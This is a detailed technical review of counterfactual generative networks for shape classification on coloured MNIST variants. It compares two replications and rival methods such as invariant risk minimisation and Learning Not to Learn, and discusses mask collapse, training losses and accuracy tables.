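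The difference matters on digits because replacing m by 1 − m and exchanging f and b in the blending rule gives exactly the same image. The entropy term and the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same symmetry. A digit that covers 15% of the image has a mask average of 0.15, and its inverted mask has an average of 0.85, which is also within the limits. The losses therefore do not determine whether the filling mechanism generates the digit or the background. Only the printed formula would favour the normal arrangement, but it would also push a thin 1 and a thick 8 towards covering the same area.

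Inverting the masks for all ten classes would not harm a shape classifier, since the shape would still come from the shape label, but inverting them for only some classes would. On Wildlife MNIST, where real digits are striped and real backgrounds veiny, an inverted mask for the 3s would usually produce veiny 3s on striped backgrounds, while the other digits stayed mostly striped. A classifier could then recognise the generated 3s by their pattern and miss the real ones, which are striped.

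### Collapsed masks and the border penalty

Bagad and colleagues ran into a failure of this kind when they trained the generator on digits from scratch. With the default settings in Sauer and Geiger's code, some digits came out almost perfectly, but the masks of others turned into a black disc in the middle with a white border, and those digits then stopped improving. Sauer and Geiger do not mention the problem in their paper.

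The collapsed mask resembles an inverted mask without the outline of the digit. The filling mechanism generates the border, and the background mechanism generates the disc. Neither can produce a digit, because the shuffling breaks up any shape they create.

If the size limits are 0.1 and 0.9, the shape loss does nothing to prevent this state. A mask of pure black and white has zero entropy. A disc that touches all four edges leaves 21% of the image white, and a smaller disc leaves more, so the mask's average is within the limits unless the disc is very small. The entropy term may even make recovery harder. To change a pixel in the disc from 0 to 1, training has to move it through 0.5, where the entropy is highest. The adversarial loss would have to outweigh that penalty, and it provides little guidance when the rest of the image is wrong. This explanation comes from the formulas, and Bagad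 and colleagues did not test it.

They first tried changing the settings, without success. The names in the configuration files did not match the descriptions in the paper, so it was unclear which setting controlled which loss. They then added a third term to the shape loss: the sum of the mask values within 3 pixels of the edge, divided by the number of pixels in the image. MNIST digits are centred and their borders almost empty, so this term is close to zero for a correct mask. In a 28 by 28 image, the border contains 300 of the 784 pixels, so the term is 0.38 when the border is completely white.

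The penalty made training much more consistent. Classifiers trained on the resulting images reached an average test accuracy of 89.8% on colored MNIST, compared with the 95.1% that Sauer and Geiger report. Bagad and colleagues ran this experiment more than once, unlike most of the others in their replication, and counted how many of the ten digits had intact masks in each run. The experiment took 48 hours of GPU time, on top of the 112 hours they spent reproducing the original experiments.

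They also found that the number of intact masks correlated strongly with the classifier's accuracy. If the mask for the 3s has collapsed, every generated image with the shape label 3 shows a disc, and the classifier learns nothing from those images about what a 3 looks like. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a classifier trained on generated images alone could lose about ten percentage points for each collapsed mask. Looking at one mask per class before training the classifier would reveal the problem.

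The penalty works because the digits are centred and have empty margins. This is extra information about where the object is, and it would be wrong for photographs in which an animal reaches the edge.

### Structural similarity and colour jitter

Ankit and colleagues also had trouble with colored MNIST in their replication. When they trained the generator from scratch on it, the digits lost their shape, while those for double-colored and Wildlife MNIST looked much better. The same architecture worked well on colored MNIST with the trained weights that Sauer and Geiger had published, so the problem is in the training, not the network's design. Ankit and colleagues found no clear explanation, but they suspect that the published settings differ from those used to produce the published results.

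They tried to improve the images with a loss based on structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are. It compares small regions of the two images and multiplies three scores:

- luminance, which compares the average brightness μ of the two regions: 2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)
- contrast, which compares their standard deviations σ: 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)
- structure, which is the correlation between their pixels: σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂)

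The full formulas contain small constants that prevent division by zero, and optional exponents to weight the scores. The loss is 1 − SSIM. If one region is an exact copy of the other at half the brightness, luminance and contrast are both 0.8 and structure is 1, so SSIM is 0.64 and the loss is 0.36. If the strokes are in different places, the structure score falls. Ankit and colleagues hoped this loss would preserve outlines better than the existing losses.

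A separate test used colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the generator's training images. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on images from each version of the generator.

| Generator | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 96.4% | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Trained from scratch | 61.1% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| From scratch, with SSIM loss | 44.8% | 87.9% | 77.6% |
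| From scratch, with colour jitter | not reported | 78.6% | 10% |

The SSIM loss raised accuracy on Wildlife MNIST by almost 16 points and lowered it on colored MNIST by about as much. The generated Wildlife digits had crisper outlines. But the scores are too unstable to credit the loss with the whole gain. In their main comparison, Ankit and colleagues trained generators from scratch without the SSIM loss and got 72.9% on Wildlife MNIST when the classifier's training set included real images and 75.3% when it didn't. The score with the SSIM loss is only two to five points higher. On colored MNIST, the same two setups got 69.0% and 43.9% respectively, so the drop to 44.8% is within the range they got without the SSIM loss.

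SSIM is also difficult to use on digits because it needs a pair of images to compare. In the version for photographs, each generated picture has a target that it should reproduce. On digits, the adversarial loss only requires a generated 7 to look like a real 7, not like any particular one. Ankit and colleagues say they compare the generated image with the "ground truth" but do not explain how they chose it for digits. If they compared each generated digit with an arbitrary real one of the same class, the loss would push the generator towards an average handwriting and reduce the variety of shapes.

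Colour jitter reduced accuracy more. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance level on Wildlife MNIST and by about eight points on double-colored MNIST. In the samples for double-colored MNIST, the 6 gradually lost its shape, and the 0 and the 1 had different colours than before. Ankit and colleagues suggest that the generator may be overfitting to the backgrounds.

A simpler explanation is that the jitter makes the generator's task harder, because it has to learn a wide range of colours for each class instead of one, with the same network and number of training steps. Random hue changes worked well for Ilse and colleagues because they changed the classifier's images, and the classifier should ignore colour. The CGN has to learn colour accurately before it can mix it, and a score of 10% on Wildlife MNIST suggests that it also failed to learn usable shapes.

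Failed runs at least take little time to repeat. On one ordinary graphics card, Ankit and colleagues trained the generator in about 0.6 hours each for colored MNIST and double-colored MNIST, and 3.5 hours for Wildlife MNIST, although elsewhere in the paper they give roughly one hour for each dataset.

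## Training the shape classifier and testing it on randomised digits

Once the generator can combine shapes, fillings and backgrounds from different classes, it can supply as many labelled training images as the classifier needs. Sauer and Geiger trained a classifier on these images for each of the three digit datasets. The classifiers' accuracy on the randomised test sets is the main evidence that the method works.

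### The procedure

The generator's weights no longer change at this stage. Making a counterfactual image takes four steps:

1. Draw random noise for the mechanisms.
2. Draw three digit classes independently, with equal probability for each digit: Y1 for the shape, Y2 for the filling and Y3 for the background.
3. Run the mechanisms to get a mask, a filling and a background, and blend them into one image.
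4. Store the image with the shape label Y1 and discard Y2 and Y3.

If the three classes are 4, 1 and 7, the result is a 4 in the colour of the 1s on the background of the 7s, labelled 4. Keeping the noise and drawing new classes gives several images from one noise sample. On colored MNIST, the third class, Y3, has no effect because every class has a black background.

The classifier is a small convolutional network. It applies the same small filters at every position in the image and turns the results into ten probabilities, one for each digit. Sauer and Geiger used the same architecture for every method they compared, so the differences in accuracy don't come from it.

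The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives the teal 4 a 0.7 probability of being a 4, the loss is 0.36. If it relies on colour and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, the loss is 4.61.

On the original digits of double-colored MNIST, a network can bring this loss close to zero by using colour alone. On counterfactual images, the lowest average loss it can reach with colour alone is ln 10, or 2.30, by giving each digit a probability of 10%. It can reach a lower loss only by using the mask. Ordinary training is therefore enough, with no extra loss term and no colour labels for the classifier.

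### Accuracy on the randomised test sets

Sauer and Geiger's classifier, trained on both real and counterfactual images, correctly classified 95.1% of the digits in colored MNIST, 89.0% in double-colored MNIST and 85.7% in Wildlife MNIST, on test sets of 10,000 digits each. The ordinarily trained classifier did no better than guessing on the last two, so nearly all of the improvement over guessing there comes from the counterfactual images.

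High accuracy on random colours suggests that the classifier ignores colour, but comparing test sets with different colourings is more direct. In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger report testing a shape classifier on three versions of double-colored MNIST, in which the correlation between colours and label was 90%, 95% or 100%. A classifier that relied on colour would do better as the correlation rose. Theirs scored 85.05%, 85.08% and 85.14%, so the colours made practically no difference.

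These are also the only digit scores they report as averages over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points over three random seeds. However, they seem to have used one trained generator for all three runs, so this figure doesn't include the variation between generators, which is much larger in the replications. They also don't explain why these scores are about four points below the 89.0% in their main results.

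### Ordinary generated images as a control

The counterfactual images might have helped only because they added training data. To check this, Sauer and Geiger trained another classifier on real digits and images from an ordinary GAN, in which colour and shape still match. Bagad and colleagues repeated the experiment and also trained a classifier on GAN images alone.

| Training images | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
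|---|---|---|---|
| Real and counterfactual (Sauer and Geiger) | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Real and GAN (Sauer and Geiger) | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Real and GAN (Bagad and colleagues) | 41.5% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| GAN only (Bagad and colleagues) | 32.5% | 10.6% | 11.2% |

Adding GAN images had no effect on accuracy on the two harder datasets. On colored MNIST, both teams found that adding them raised accuracy by four or five points over training on real digits alone. One possible reason is that the added images include more digits whose colour fits two classes, so the classifier can only tell those classes apart by shape.

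Sauer and Geiger didn't describe their GAN, so Bagad and colleagues chose a standard convolutional design. The two sets of results agree, so the outcome is unlikely to depend on a particular GAN.

Common forms of data augmentation have the same limitation. Reddy and colleagues point out that rotating or scaling an image can't separate an object's colour from its shape. CutMix assembles a new image from patches of several others, but the strokes in each patch keep their original colour and background, so the spurious pairing remains.

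The control rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but the GAN and the CGN also differ in how their images look. A tighter control would use the CGN and give all three mechanisms the same label. Those images would have the same masks and textures as the counterfactual ones, but without the random mixing. Neither Sauer and Geiger nor the two replication teams report this control. It would probably not change the conclusion, because colour and background would again reveal the label in every training image.

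### Number of counterfactual images

Sauer and Geiger kept the 50,000 real digits fixed and increased the number of counterfactual images from 10,000 to a million. Test accuracy on all three datasets rose as they added counterfactual images. With fewer than 10,000, the classifier was only slightly better than one trained on real digits alone.

In this experiment, a larger set contains more varied examples, but it also makes the real digits a smaller part of the training data, which by itself makes colour less useful for classification. Repeating the experiment without real digits would separate the two effects.

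Bagad and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 counterfactual images. Most of the improvement came from the increase to 100,000. The increase to 1,000,000 brought no significant gain, and accuracy on colored MNIST fell slightly. Scores on colored MNIST differed by no more than about five points, while those on Wildlife MNIST varied by more than 30.

The number of possible combinations may explain this difference. Colored MNIST has a hundred pairs of shape and colour, so 10,000 images provide about a hundred examples of each pair. The other two datasets have a thousand combinations, so 10,000 images provide only about ten examples of each, and matching Colored MNIST's coverage takes 100,000. Wildlife MNIST also has more variation within each combination, because every texture patch is different.

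Ankit and colleagues found the same upward trend, but their scores were higher than those in the original charts, especially with only 10,000 counterfactual images. They suspect that Sauer and Geiger made the charts with different generators from the ones they later published.

The replications give less support for making several images from each noise sample. Sauer and Geiger found that this helped, but Bagad and colleagues compared one, five, ten and, on the two harder datasets, twenty images per sample and saw no significant effect. For a set of a given size, making several images per sample also reduces the variety in handwriting, which a shape classifier needs. A set of 10,000 images with ten colourings of each digit has only 1,000 different handwritten shapes.

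### Accuracy in the two replications

Bagad and colleagues made their counterfactual images with the generators that Sauer and Geiger had published, and ran most experiments once. Ankit and colleagues also used the published generators, and trained new ones with the published settings. They generated a million counterfactual images for each classifier because that number gave scores close to the original ones. Both teams trained classifiers with and without real digits.

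| Generator and training images | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Bagad and colleagues, published generators, counterfactual only | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Bagad and colleagues, published generators, real and counterfactual | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Ankit and colleagues, published generators, counterfactual only | 92.7% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
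| Ankit and colleagues, published generators, real and counterfactual | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues, retrained generators, counterfactual only | 43.9% | 87.9% | 75.3% |
| Ankit and colleagues, retrained generators, real and counterfactual | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

With the published generators, eleven of the twelve scores are within five points of the original ones. The exception is the 62.8% on Wildlife MNIST. (Ankit and colleagues write that their test scores differ by less than 1.5 points, but the largest difference in their table is 3.3.) These scores are good evidence for the second half of the method. Other people can train a classifier that largely ignores colour and texture if they have images from these particular generators.

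It is weaker evidence for the first half, because neither team had to produce a working generator to get these scores. When Ankit and colleagues trained their own generators, only the double-colored MNIST result matched the original paper. Compared with the published generators, scores fell by 10 to 15 points on Wildlife MNIST, and on colored MNIST by 28 points with real digits and 49 without. Bagad and colleagues needed their border penalty to train their own generators reliably.

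The classifier that scored 43.9% reached a training accuracy of 98.7%, even though Ankit and colleagues report that the digits from its generator had lost their shape. Colour doesn't distinguish the classes in counterfactual images, so the deformed masks must have differed from class to class in some way that real handwriting does not. High accuracy on generated images therefore doesn't show that the generator works, and the classifier must be tested on real digits to reveal the failure.

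### Real digits in the classifier's training set

Sauer and Geiger write that they train on both real and counterfactual images, but Bagad and colleagues found that the published code uses only counterfactual ones. Ankit and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity, which is why both teams tried both versions. The change in accuracy from adding real digits, in percentage points, was:

| Generator | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
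|---|---|---|---|
| Published (Bagad and colleagues) | +3.6 | −1.0 | −18.6 |
| Published (Ankit and colleagues) | +4.3 | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| Retrained (Ankit and colleagues) | +25.1 | +0.6 | −2.4 |

On colored MNIST, real digits helped in all three cases. Even an ordinarily trained classifier learns some shape from this dataset, and real handwriting can correct for faults in the generated shapes. The gain was largest with the retrained generator, which produced the worst shapes. On double-colored MNIST, real digits made little difference.

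Ankit and colleagues concluded that the ambiguity was inconsequential for the published generators. They also write that real digits significantly improved the results with their retrained generators, but that is true only of colored MNIST. The ambiguity did matter for Bagad and colleagues, since the same choice lowered their score on Wildlife MNIST by almost 19 points. They call this drop surprising and don't explain it.

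The spurious cue in the real digits can explain only part of the drop. Texture still predicts the label in those digits, so a classifier trained on them can use it when the shape is unclear, as with the digit that could be a 4 or a 9. But in the real images of Wildlife MNIST, the filling and the background always come from the same class. An image where they come from different classes can't be a real training digit, so an ideal predictor would classify it by shape alone. In the randomised test set, the two match in one image out of ten, and in a tenth of those they also match the shape. Training on the real images could therefore make an ideal predictor wrong on at most 9% of the test digits, which is less than half of the observed drop.

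A real network may not behave like the ideal predictor. It might treat the filling and the background as separate weak signs of the class, and then be misled whenever either is wrong. It might also recognise which textures are generated and rely on texture only in real images, including the test digits. Qraitem and colleagues describe this danger. This second possibility would fit Wildlife MNIST better than the other two datasets, because a stripe pattern is harder to imitate than a plain colour.

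Neither idea explains why Ankit and colleagues gained three points with the same published generators, but the number of counterfactual images might. Ankit and colleagues used a million, twenty for every real digit, while Bagad and colleagues do not state how many they used for this comparison. If it was 50,000 or 100,000, real digits made up a half or a third of their training set and had far more influence than they did for Ankit and colleagues.

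Chance is another possibility, but a random drop of 19 points looks unlikely because Sauer and Geiger's three seeds gave nearly identical scores on double-colored MNIST. Wildlife MNIST seems less stable. In a separate comparison, Ankit and colleagues report a score of only 71.9% for the published Wildlife generator, 13 to 16 points below their scores in the table above, and they don't explain that difference either. Some setting that neither team recorded may have a large effect on this dataset.

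Finding out would take little computing. Bagad and colleagues spent six GPU hours on the digit classifiers in their main comparison, so somebody could train several Wildlife classifiers for each mix and each number of images within a few days.

The accuracies also don't show which version Sauer and Geiger used for their published results. Their score on colored MNIST is closer to the replications with real digits, while their scores on the other two datasets are closer to the replications without them. Bagad and colleagues wrote to Sauer and Geiger about the set-up of some experiments, but the reply came late and answered only some of the questions.

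### The cost of imperfect generation

At 89.0%, the classifier still gets about one digit in nine wrong. Some of these errors may be unavoidable for this network and these colours, for example when a digit has nearly the same colour as its background. The rest come from differences between the generated digits and real ones. Training the same network on real handwritten digits with truly random colours would show how many errors come from each source. Sauer and Geiger give no such score, although they could easily have made the data by colouring the 50,000 training digits in the same way as the 10,000 test digits. If a classifier trained on those scored 98% on double-colored MNIST, imperfect generation would account for nine points of the shortfall; if it scored 91%, for only two.

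*Learning from Failure* reports the nearest available figure, 96.4%, for a network trained on unbiased coloured digits. The comparison is rough because the digits and the network were different, but it suggests that the 95.1% on colored MNIST leaves little room for improvement. There is no comparable figure for the other two datasets.

The replications contain some indirect evidence. The training accuracy of the classifiers trained only on counterfactual images was presumably measured on those same images. If so, both the training images and the test digits have random colours or textures, so a difference in accuracy between them must have another cause.

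| | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy (Bagad and colleagues) | 99.4% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Drop on test digits, in points | 7.1 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
| Training accuracy (Ankit and colleagues) | 100.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Drop on test digits, in points | 7.3 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

The two teams' drops are within a point of each other, even though their accuracies differ by up to four points. Both teams used the published generators, so the drop probably comes from those generators. Memorisation of the training images could explain part of it, but a small network is unlikely to memorise the million images that Ankit and colleagues used. Most of the drop is probably due to learning from generated shapes and textures, and this effect is about twice as large for Wildlife MNIST as for the coloured digits.

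Sauer and Geiger's test with correlated colours supports this reading. Their shape classifier got 15% of the digits wrong even when every digit had the colours of its own class. Misleading colours can't have caused those errors, so the classifier must have failed to recognise those digits' shapes.

It is less clear exactly what is wrong with the generated digits. Ambekar, Tafuro and colleagues (2022), in *SKDCGN*, blame the masks. Their team overlaps with that of the second replication, and their main aim was to copy the CGN into smaller networks. In a side experiment on double-colored MNIST, they multiplied the mask by 0.75 before blending, so that a quarter of the background showed through even in the middle of a stroke. The classifier trained on these images was more accurate, and from this they infer that the masks are noisy and blur the boundaries between some digits.

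The result doesn't establish this, because multiplying by 0.75 weakens the correct parts of a mask as much as the faulty ones. A mask that is 1.0 on the stroke and wrongly 0.4 beside it becomes 0.75 and 0.3, so the error is just as large relative to the stroke. The gain may instead come from training on harder images. Semi-transparent strokes have less contrast with the background, which may have made the classifier better at finding digits whose colour is close to that of the background. Comparing the generated masks with the outlines of real digits would test for noise more directly.

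### Attention maps

Bagad and colleagues used Grad-CAM to check whether the classifier's higher accuracy comes from relying on the digit. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a network's answer. It starts from a convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small maps, each marking where one learned feature occurs. It weights each map by how strongly, on average, the chosen class's score would respond to a change in the map's values. It then adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

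Bagad and colleagues measured how well each heatmap matched the digit's true outline using intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the total area that they cover. If a digit covers 100 pixels, the highlighted region covers 150 and they share 60, the score is 60/190, or 0.32. A perfect match scores 1. On all three datasets, the average score over the test digits was higher for the classifier trained on counterfactual images than for the one trained on the original digits. They give the averages only in a bar chart, which ends at 0.6.

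The maps show only where the useful information was. On colored MNIST, the spurious cue is the colour of the strokes, so a classifier that used only colour would also use the digit's pixels, and a higher overlap is poor evidence that the classifier uses shape. The measure is more informative on double-colored and Wildlife MNIST, where half of the spurious information is in the background. There, a higher overlap suggests that the classifier has stopped using the background, but it might still use the colour or texture of the strokes.

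A low overlap is also ambiguous. Empty space is part of a digit's shape, since the hole in a 0 and the gap at the top of an open 4 help to identify them. A good shape classifier may respond to those areas, which lowers the overlap. Heatmaps are also coarse. If the network has reduced a 28 by 28 pixel image to a 7 by 7 map, each cell covers a block four pixels wide, which is wider than many strokes. Even a classifier that used only the strokes would score well below 1.

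In a second analysis, Bagad and colleagues plotted the features that the network computes for each digit of colored MNIST in two dimensions, using t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together. For the classifier trained on counterfactual images, the clusters for 4, 7 and 9 lay near each other, as did those for 3, 5 and 8. The digits in each group have similar outlines. A classifier that relied on colour should instead place the 1s near the 3s, since both are bluish green. The groups did not appear for the classifier trained on the original digits. Distances between clusters in t-SNE plots are not very reliable, but Bagad and colleagues report that the plots for the other two datasets were consistent with this one.

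Neither analysis measures invariance directly. One could do so by changing a test digit's colour, keeping its strokes the same, and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. Kim and colleagues came close when they recoloured the whole test set for an ordinary network. For classifiers trained on CGN images, the closest equivalent is the nearly constant scores at colour correlations of 90%, 95% and 100%, but Sauer and Geiger report these only for double-colored MNIST.

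## How the method is told that shape is the right cue

In the training images of Wildlife MNIST, the digit's shape, its stripes and its veiny background all match the label, so a rule based on any one of the three can classify every training image correctly. Someone who wanted a classifier for stripes could have collected the same images with the same labels, so no training procedure can identify the intended rule from them alone. Kim and colleagues call this "an ill-posed problem" unless there is additional information.

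Ordinary training tends to settle on the easiest rule, so the designer has to add information to get a different one.

### The designer's two choices in the CGN

Sauer and Geiger twice add the information that shape is the right cue. They first decide that an image consists of a mask, a filling and a background, and build a mechanism for each. The training images don't require this division. Another designer could, for example, have separated stroke thickness from outline.

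They then choose the shape label Y1 as the classifier's target. This choice takes one line of code, whereas the first determines the whole design of the generator. If they stored the filling's label Y2 with the same images instead, the classifier would learn the digit's colour and ignore its shape. With Y3, it would learn the background.

Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that they assume the causal structure is known, which they call a much stronger assumption than is usual in research on separating the properties of images. The two rival methods in their experiments also need outside information, but of different kinds.

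### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method, needs training data from several environments, such as different countries, and a record of which environment each image came from. The link between the spurious cue and the label has to vary between environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is unreliable. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary property can create new spurious correlations.

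IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Checking this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again whenever the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises this sum over the environments e:

Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a factor that multiplies the output. The derivative shows whether the loss would fall if all predictions in that environment became slightly more or less confident. It is zero when the overall level of confidence is right. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

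In the two-colour MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, colour matches the label for 80% of the digits in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape matches it for 75% in both. The table compares a colour-only predictor with a shape-only one. Its figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each answer | 85% | 75% |
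| Average loss over both environments | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Derivative where colour is right for 80% | +0.087 | 0 |
| Derivative where colour is right for 90% | −0.087 | 0 |
| Sum to minimise | 0.845 + 0.015λ | 1.125 |

A confidence of 85% is too high for colour in one environment and too low in the other, so the colour predictor incurs a penalty in both. The training loss plus λ times this penalty is lower for colour in ordinary training, where λ = 0, but lower for shape once λ exceeds about 19.

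In the experiment, IRM reached a test accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and a ceiling of 75%. Its training accuracy was only 70.8%, as expected of a network that mostly no longer uses colour.

A network that gives every image the same 50:50 answer also has zero penalty on this dataset, so only the loss term can steer training away from it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like such a case. On two sets of coloured digits, one variant of IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69, which is ln 2, the loss of a 50:50 guess between two classes. Another variant did better on one of the two sets, with a test loss of 0.47 against 0.73 for ordinary training.

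### Cases in which IRM fails

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds the invariant predictor, but their proof covers only linear models with enough environments that differ sufficiently from each other. Later work found that IRM can fail even on very simple problems.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each coloured digit to two values, one for shape and one for colour. Both values and the label are either +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. With the percentages of two-colour MNIST, the practical form of IRM correctly ignores colour. They then make shape match the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% in one environment and 75% in the other. The table gives the predictions for a digit whose shape value is +1, and the loss on a test set where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

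| Predictor | Colour value +1 | Colour value −1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Practical form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The practical form of IRM relies on colour more than ordinary training does. This is possible because the penalty depends on only one number per environment, a derivative. In the first environment, the best predictions from shape and colour together would be 0.95 when the two agree and 0.38 when they disagree. IRM's predictions are slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors cancel in the derivative. The same happens in the second environment, so the penalty is zero in both. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments do not always prevent this failure.

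*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM needs more training environments than there are spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features has the same best classifier in every training environment. A predictor that uses this combination meets IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the predictor that ignores spurious features, so IRM selects it.

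For non-linear models, one can construct a predictor that uses only the right features on inputs close to the training data and adds the spurious ones everywhere else. It behaves correctly on almost all the training data, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. But its accuracy is close to zero in a new environment where the spurious correlations are reversed. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but not that training a network would find one. Still, a low penalty in training is poor evidence of how a model will behave on very different images.

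### Learning Not to Learn

The method of Kim and colleagues, Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), works with a single environment, but the designer has to name the spurious cue. It uses three networks. The first, f, turns an image into features. The second, g, predicts the digit from those features, and the third, h, predicts the colour from them. The aim is to minimise

classification loss + λ · I(colour; features)

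where I is the mutual information. It equals the uncertainty about the colour minus the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. The first part depends only on the data, so f has to increase the second.

That remaining uncertainty is hard to compute, so Kim and colleagues use h to estimate it. They train h to predict the colour as well as it can. At the same time, they train f to make h's predictions uncertain and wrong, partly by reversing the sign of the training signal that passes from h to f. If the training succeeds, h ends up unable to predict the colour because the features no longer contain it.

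Colour needs no labelling by hand. A program shrinks the image and rounds its colour values to eight levels, and h has to predict the result. Other cues, such as the age of a person in a photograph, need labels.

On the pet photographs, LNTL raised accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats from 75.0% to 90.3%. The gain was smaller on faces. Kim and colleagues trained a network to recognise gender from pictures of women under 30 and men of 40 or older. LNTL raised accuracy on women of 40 or older and men under 30 from 59.9% to 68.0%. They suspect that age and gender are not fully independent in faces, so removing one also removes useful information about the other.

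The coloured digits create a similar conflict. If colour matches the class perfectly, any feature that identifies a 4 also reveals that the digit has the colour of the 4s. Even a pure shape feature then has high mutual information with colour, and the penalty can't reach zero unless g stops recognising digits. LNTL can still favour shape, probably because the colours vary within each class. A colour feature gets a larger penalty because it also reveals the exact shade, which a shape feature does not.

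The same difficulty affects a simpler correction by Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*. He trains an ordinary network and takes the features from its last hidden layer. For each feature, he uses a linear regression on the training set to estimate how much depends on the label and how much on the colour. He then subtracts the estimated colour effect from the features of both training and test images, and trains a new classifier on the result. If colour and label always matched, the regression could not separate their effects. Suppose a feature is 5 units higher for class 1, and all digits of class 1 are red. The label could account for all 5 units, the colour could, or each could account for part.

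In his experiments with red and green digits, colour and label did not match perfectly, and the corrected classifier kept its accuracy as the link between them changed. It was also more stable than a classifier trained on data in which he had balanced colour and label. His method needs the colour of every test image to be recorded too. When the link was the same in testing as in training, the correction lowered accuracy, because colour was still useful. The designer has to know or assume that the link will change, since colour is the wrong cue only if it does.

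### Scores on the three datasets

Sauer and Geiger tested both rival methods on their digits. For IRM, they varied the correlation between label and spurious cues across environments.

| Method | Extra information | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, two environments | Correlations of 90% and 100% | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | Correlations of 90%, 92.5%, 95%, 97.5% and 100% | not reported | 78.9% | 76.8% |
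| LNTL | Colour is spurious | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |

The classifiers trained with the CGN scored higher than all of these (95.1%, 89.0% and 85.7%). Sauer and Geiger conclude that IRM and LNTL have trouble with more complex data. They suggest that IRM may not pick up the differences between environments when there are only a few, and they consider it unrealistic to keep adding environments when the data doesn't come from a simulation.

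The comparison is not like for like, because IRM's training images included some digits with the colours of another class, and the CGN's did not. Such digits occur when the correlation is 90%, and *Learning from Failure* calls them bias-conflicting. If the environments are equally large, about one digit in twenty is bias-conflicting, with either two environments or five. These digits remove the ambiguity, because a rule based on colour misclassifies them and only the shape rule is right on every image.

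Ordinary training might therefore also have learned some shape from IRM's data. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related point in the dialogue that closes their paper, where they say that ordinary training can in principle find an invariant predictor if a rule with zero error exists and the data come from many environments. Sauer and Geiger compare IRM only with a network trained on the original digits, where colour always predicts the label. Part of the improvement on double-colored MNIST, from 10.3% to 67.7%, may therefore come from the bias-conflicting digits and not from IRM's penalty. Sauer and Geiger could have tested this by training an ordinary classifier on IRM's environments.

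The penalty may have had little effect on Wildlife MNIST. With two environments, IRM reached 99.9% accuracy in training and 11.3% in testing. If the training score covers both environments, the network also classified nearly all the bias-conflicting digits correctly. It could have used texture for most digits and memorised the exceptions. When a network classifies almost every training image correctly and with high confidence, both the loss and its derivative are close to zero, whatever cue it uses. On two-colour MNIST, a network would have to memorise far more exceptions, since a quarter of the labels contradict the shape.

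Using five environments instead of two raised IRM's score on Wildlife MNIST by 65 points, so IRM can work on textures. Sauer and Geiger don't say whether each environment had the same number of images in both experiments. If so, the experiment with five environments also had two and a half times as much data, including more bias-conflicting digits.

LNTL's score on Wildlife MNIST is also hard to interpret. Sauer and Geiger describe LNTL as treating colour as spurious, but the spurious cue in this dataset is texture, and they don't mention giving LNTL any texture labels. If the third network predicted only colours, LNTL was trained to remove colour information rather than texture information.

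The CGN was helped too, because its blending rule matches the way the datasets were made. Someone who knows how they were made could find the shape without a generator. On colored MNIST, turning every non-black pixel white would be enough. Kim and colleagues similarly converted the digits to grey for training and testing, and the resulting network was about as accurate as LNTL. Separating the two colours in each image would probably work on double-colored MNIST, but converting to grey would not remove the stripes in Wildlife MNIST. Sauer and Geiger report no baseline of this kind.

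The results show that the CGN can produce a shape classifier from data in which the cues never disagree, if the designer can describe how the images are put together. Whether it would beat IRM or LNTL given the same information remains untested. Where bias-conflicting images exist, some other methods need neither environments nor colour labels. *Learning from Failure* trains one network to be biased, and trains a second with more weight on the images the first does badly on. This assumes that the spurious cue is easier to learn than shape, and if every training image fits the spurious rule, there are almost no useful images to give more weight to.

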